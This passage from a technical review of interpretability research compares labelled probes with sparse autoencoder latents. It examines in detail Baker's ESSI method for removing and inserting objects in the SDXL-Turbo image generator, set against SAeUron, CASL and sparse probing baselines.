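A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was about as accurate as the linear probe on parts of speech, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model because it scored nearly as well on the control task.

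*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes the control as assigning random labels to inputs. If each photograph had its own random label, the control would test only memorisation, because nothing in a new photograph could predict its label. A closer equivalent would assign a random label to each kind of object and use it for every image of that kind. For example, cats, buses and umbrellas could be labelled "yes", and dogs, trains and chairs "no".

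A linear probe trained to separate images of cats, buses and umbrellas from images of other objects might well succeed on new images by adding the directions for those three objects and subtracting the directions for the others. Its success would not mean that the model has a single concept covering all three. Similarly, a good probe for "vehicle" may only add up the directions for cars, buses and trains. Such a probe is adequate for finding vehicles, but it gives little evidence that the model groups them.

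### Searching for concepts nobody has labelled

A latent that responds to all the members of a category is better evidence of a grouping in the model, because training the autoencoder involved no category labels. Olson and colleagues looked for such latents in DINOv2 with WordNet, which arranges ImageNet's classes in a tree of broader and narrower categories. If a latent is active for the classes in a set $C$, and $L$ is the set of all ImageNet classes in the smallest WordNet category that contains them, its coverage is

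$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L|} .$$

Of 491,520 latents from all 40 layers, 479 had coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions. One layer had 90 latents that each covered a whole category made up of several classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. These are a tiny share of the dictionary, but nobody had to propose the categories before training it.

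Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are best suited to this kind of discovery. They distinguish tasks in which the concept is an input from those in which it is an output. For "Does this photograph show an umbrella?", the concept is already known, so a researcher can train a probe for it. For "What do the photographs that this classifier gets wrong have in common?", the concept is the answer, and the researcher would have to guess it before training a probe. With a dictionary, the researcher can check thousands of latents for those that are more active on the misclassified photographs.

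The concept need not be new to science. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to find which concepts predict how many people click on a headline. The answer may be something as familiar as surprise, but the researcher did not know in advance to test for it. Once the search has identified the concept, a labelled probe can be trained for it.

Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain why latents did badly in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, where the concept for every task was specified in advance. They also point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. This loss of information cannot be the whole explanation, since some classifiers did better on DINOv2's latents than on its embeddings. Peng and colleagues acknowledge newer results in which autoencoders do well on known concepts too.

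Inspecting latents one by one can also expose faults in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to classify texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT, and found that one of the most useful latents responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with one, so a classifier could do well using only that difference. The team later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe on other text and looking at what activated it, so the latents were not essential, but their existing descriptions made the search easier.

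Those descriptions can be wrong, however. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

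## From an object word to latents in the image generator SDXL

Researchers can also use labelled probes to choose latents, rather than comparing probes with latents. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, starts from an object word such as "dog" and uses probes to decide which SDXL latents represent it. SDXL is a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture matching a text prompt. Its inner layers carry information about which objects the picture will show and where.

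Baker uses SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL that can generate an image in a single step, and existing autoencoders that Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained in *One-Step is Enough*. Each of four blocks of layers that use the prompt has its own TopK autoencoder with 5,120 latents. The autoencoder encodes what its block adds to the activations at each position of a 16 × 16 grid. Baker's main results come from the last block before the network's narrowest part.

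### Labels from a segmentation model

For each object, Baker puts the word into 25 prompt templates, such as "a dog in the jungle", and generates one image per prompt. SAM 3, a model that finds whatever a short phrase names, then outlines the object in each image. A patch of the grid is positive if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline, and negative otherwise.

This search needs no hand-labelled pictures of dogs, although SAM 3 itself was trained on annotated images. SAM 3's mistakes become labelling errors. For example, if it misses a dog, all of that dog's patches count as negative.

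The positive and negative patches come from the same images, so a probe can't separate them by the style of the picture or the wording of the prompt. But the probe learns only to distinguish a dog from its surroundings, not from a cat. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in language models, where a probe trained to tell politicians' names from random words may detect people in general. Baker relies on the ranking of the latents to favour those specific to dogs.

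### Ranking latents and choosing how many to keep

Let $\mu_i(c)$ be the average activation of latent $i$ inside the outlines of object $c$, and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ its average inside the outlines of all the other objects. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)} .$$

It measures how much larger a latent's share of the total activation is on this object than on others. This invented example has only four latents.

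| Latent | Activation on dogs | Share | Activation on other objects | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog faces | 3.0 | 0.300 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| Fur | 4.0 | 0.400 | 1.6 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Paws | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Outlines | 2.0 | 0.200 | 5.8 | 0.725 | −0.525 |

The fur latent is the most active on dogs, but the dog-face latent ranks first because cats, bears and rabbits also have fur. Baker discards latents that score zero or less, such as those for outlines.

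Baker then uses logistic regression probes to choose how many of the top latents to keep. He trains one probe on all the latents and looks for the smallest $k$, up to 64, for which a probe on the top $k$ reaches 95 per cent of the full probe's accuracy. Suppose the full probe classifies 96 per cent of held-out patches correctly, so the target is 91.2 per cent. A binary search tests 32 latents, then 16, then 8, and all three probes reach the target. With 4 latents accuracy is only 90 per cent, so the search tests 6, which are enough, and then 5, which give 91.5 per cent. The search therefore settles on $k = 5$ after training six small probes, where testing every $k$ could take up to 64. The method assumes that accuracy never falls as latents are added, which may not always hold on held-out data.

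Plain accuracy is a risky target for small objects. If a butterfly covers 7 per cent of the patches, a probe that never fires is right on 93 per cent of them and passes the test in this example. The search could then stop at a single latent that is unrelated to butterflies. Baker's prompts usually make the object the main subject, which reduces the risk.

### Removing and inserting the object

Baker judges the chosen latents by their effect on the picture, as Rajaram and colleagues did with descriptions in LLaVA-NeXT. To remove an object, Baker rescales each chosen latent $i$ at every patch:

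$$\tilde z_i = \gamma\, \bar\mu_i\, z_i .$$

Here $\bar\mu_i$ is the latent's average activation over the object's images, and $\gamma$ is the strength, which is zero or negative. If $\bar\mu_i = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -4$, an activation of 3 becomes −6. Baker subtracts only this change, multiplied by the decoder direction, from the block's output, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors do not affect the generated image.

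Baker uses a second probe to set the strength, $\gamma$. This probe reads the raw activations, so it can detect traces of the object that the chosen latents do not represent. Baker searches for the weakest $\gamma$ between −50 and 0 that leaves the probe detecting the object in at most 5 per cent of the held-out patches where it did before. The search uses stored activations and generates no further pictures.

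To insert an object, Baker adds the decoder directions of the same latents inside the outline of something else, for example to replace a bear with a sandwich. A similar probe finds the weakest strength at which 95 per cent of the patches inside the outline look like the new object. Baker also tries the removal strength with its sign reversed.

### The competing methods

Baker's ranking formula and the removal step come from *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025). The prompts show which pictures should contain an object, so *SAeUron* needs no outlines and averages each latent over the whole picture. It chooses the number of latents and the removal strength separately for each object by generating pictures and checking them with an image classifier. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, it selected an average of about 1.9 latents per object. After removal, the classifier no longer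 found the object in 84.2 per cent of the pictures meant to show it, and still recognised other objects in 90.1 per cent of the pictures meant to show them. Overall, this was the second-best result for objects, after a method that retrains part of the generator.

*Concept-aligned sparse latents* (CASL) take their supervision from CLIP. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, train a linear map $W$ from the latents $z$ to a change in the activations, $\Delta h = Wz + b$. If $x$ is the original picture and $\tilde x$ the edited one, the main part of the loss is in essence

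$$1 - \cos\big(E_I(\tilde x) - E_I(x),\; E_T(\text{“smiling face”}) - E_T(\text{“face”})\big),$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The latents with the largest weights in $W$ are then the ones for smiling. A classifier using only the top latent was right for 66 to 76 per cent of a balanced set of face photographs, depending on the attribute. With 16 latents, accuracy rose to 99 per cent for smiling but only to 82 per cent for big noses, although the paper puts all the attributes above 93 per cent.

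The other two competitors are sparse probing methods that Gurnee and colleagues proposed for neurons in language models. *Adaptive thresholding* trains a probe on many candidates, drops those with the smallest weights and repeats. *Optimal sparse probing* searches for the best set of a given size. Baker gives both the same patch labels from SAM 3.

### Results for 20 objects

The test uses the 20 objects in UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing concepts from image generators, with each object shown in 50 artistic styles. The removal score is the average of the share of target-object pictures in which a classifier no longer detects the object and the share of other-object pictures in which it still recognises the object. A method that left every picture unchanged would therefore score about 0.5.

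The insertion score is the *editing precision ratio* of He and colleagues, which divides the average change in the classifier's output for the target object by the average change for the other 19 objects. "Automatic" strengths come from the probes, while "searched" strengths come from generating pictures at several settings and keeping the setting with the best removal score. Baker reverses the sign of these strengths for insertion.

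| Method | Removal, automatic | Removal, searched | Insertion, automatic | Insertion, searched | Operations to choose latents (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.99 | 2.64 | 27.8 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.48 | 2.52 | 27.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.86 | 1.88 | 27.9 |
| SAeUron | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.59 | 2.48 | 250,000 |
| CASL | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56,300 |

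Baker's method does worse than SAeUron at removing objects in both settings. With automatic strengths, it also does worse than SAeUron and adaptive thresholding at inserting them. The classifier still recognised 99 per cent of the other objects, so the chosen latents seem fairly specific.

ESSI's main advantage is that it needs far less computation than SAeUron. SAeUron's search tries 56 combinations of strength and number of latents on 980 prompts, which means generating 54,880 pictures for each object. Choosing latents with ESSI takes about 9,000 times fewer operations, and setting the strength with a probe adds almost nothing. But ESSI gets its best scores only when the strength is set by search, which adds 30,600 trillion operations and brings its total to about an eighth of SAeUron's. In practice, the choice is between a removal score of 0.833 with very little computation and 0.960 with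 a great deal. The two sparse probing methods need as little computation as ESSI, so the saving comes from using probes on stored activations, not from Baker's ranking.

CASL did no better at removing objects than leaving the pictures unedited, but the test suited it badly. Its edit is proportional to the chosen latent's activation, so it can do nothing where that latent is inactive. A latent for cats will usually be inactive in a picture of a flame, and the insertion score was exactly zero for 13 of the 20 objects. In the original work, He and colleagues edited faces, dogs and churches with a generator specialised in each, so a latent for mouths would be active in most of the face pictures. Baker attributes the failure partly to a change from Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the original generators were more specialised than that model.

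### When the probe stops detecting the object

With automatic strength, the second probe is supposed to detect the object in at most 5 per cent of the patches where it previously detected it. The classifier still found the object in 32 per cent of the finished pictures. Baker points out that the probe checks only one block, and later blocks, which also receive the prompt, can restore the object.

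For birds, the strength chosen with the probe must have been zero, because reusing it for insertion changed nothing. Switching the bird latents off was therefore enough to remove the probe's signal, but nearly all the pictures still showed a bird, and the removal score was 0.51. The same latents scored 0.995 with the strength found by search, so they were the right latents and the earlier strength was too weak. Losing a probe's signal at one layer is thus weak evidence that a model can no longer produce the object.

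For other objects, the problem was the selection of latents. With strengths found by search, ESSI scored 0.51 for humans, 0.56 for flowers and 0.64 for architecture, while SAeUron scored 0.87, 0.97 and 0.87. These three objects account for the whole difference between the two methods' averages. Adaptive thresholding, using the same outlines, reached 0.97 for flowers, so the dictionary had suitable latents and the labels were good enough to find them.

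This may be because the smallest set of latents that locates flowers need not include the ones that make the generator draw them. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) similarly found that language model latents that track a concept in the input rarely had a clear effect on the output. Discarding latents with little effect made steering two to three times better. SAeUron's compute-heavy search tests the effect directly, because it keeps whatever setting removes the object from real pictures.

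### How far the results can be trusted

The final scores come from a separate classifier applied to the finished pictures, so they are not circular. Baker retrained this classifier on pictures from SDXL-Turbo because the original identified the style correctly in only 6 of 100 cases. However, the strengths chosen by search have some advantage, because the search maximised the same removal score on prompts covering the same 50 styles.

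The probes use little data. Each object has only 25 pictures, and five of those are held out to choose how many latents to keep and how strongly to suppress them. These five pictures contain more than a thousand patches, but neighbouring patches are very similar. Baker also used a single random seed, so small differences such as 0.833 against 0.830 are not meaningful.

The insertion scores are even weaker evidence. Each object has only 19 edited pictures. With searched strengths, ESSI beat SAeUron on ten objects, lost on seven and tied on three, so its higher average is not convincing. The editing precision ratio also uses absolute changes, so an edit that made a picture look less like a cat would score as well as one that made it look more like a cat by the same amount. A faint edit can also score as well as a complete one. He and colleagues warn that the ratio depends on the classifier.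 For their smiling edits, it was 4.47 with a small ResNet and 2.37 with a vision transformer, the kind of classifier Baker uses.

Baker reports that ESSI has a "slight but consistent edge" in removal over the other low-compute methods. With searched strengths, ESSI does lead them at all four blocks. But only automatic strengths keep its compute low, and with those it comes last of the three methods at every block except the one used for the main results, which Baker picked because it did best in preliminary tests. Surkov and colleagues chose latents by comparing pictures from two nearly identical prompts. They found that a later block mattered most for changing objects, and they seldom selected latents from Baker's block. These results all come from one generator, and nobody has shown that the same method works on others.

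Baker also trains a probe on the raw activations. A more important omission is that the study never uses the probe's direction to remove or insert the object, so it doesn't show whether going through latents helps. Surkov and colleagues made a related comparison on the same generator, copying either selected latents or the whole difference in activations from one picture to another. Latents did better for eight of nine kinds of edit, all except deleting an object.

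### Other places for the labels

Labels can also be used earlier, while the autoencoder is training. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* that removing cartoon dogs with SAeUron also damaged cartoon flowers, because the two share latents. Their training loss therefore rewards similar latents for pictures that share a label and different latents for pictures that don't. *SAEmnesia* (2025) assigns each labelled concept its own latent. Both methods need the list of concepts before training starts, whereas Baker can search an existing dictionary for a new word.

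In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find a latent that matches a phrase without training a probe. For each latent in two other image generators, they take the 64 image patches that activate it most strongly, with no more than one per picture, and average their SigLIP 2 embeddings, giving more weight to stronger activations. They then choose the latent whose average is closest to the phrase's embedding. For "red dress", they can first subtract the embedding of "dress" so that they search for redness rather than dresses.

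One latent found this way achieved up to 86 per cent of the improvement from a direction computed with the activations of a finished target picture. That figure is probably too high, because SigLIP 2 both chose the latent and scored the result, and the team kept the best of several strengths for each picture. The method excludes every latent that was active in fewer than 64 of the generated pictures, so a search for a rare object may not find a suitable latent.
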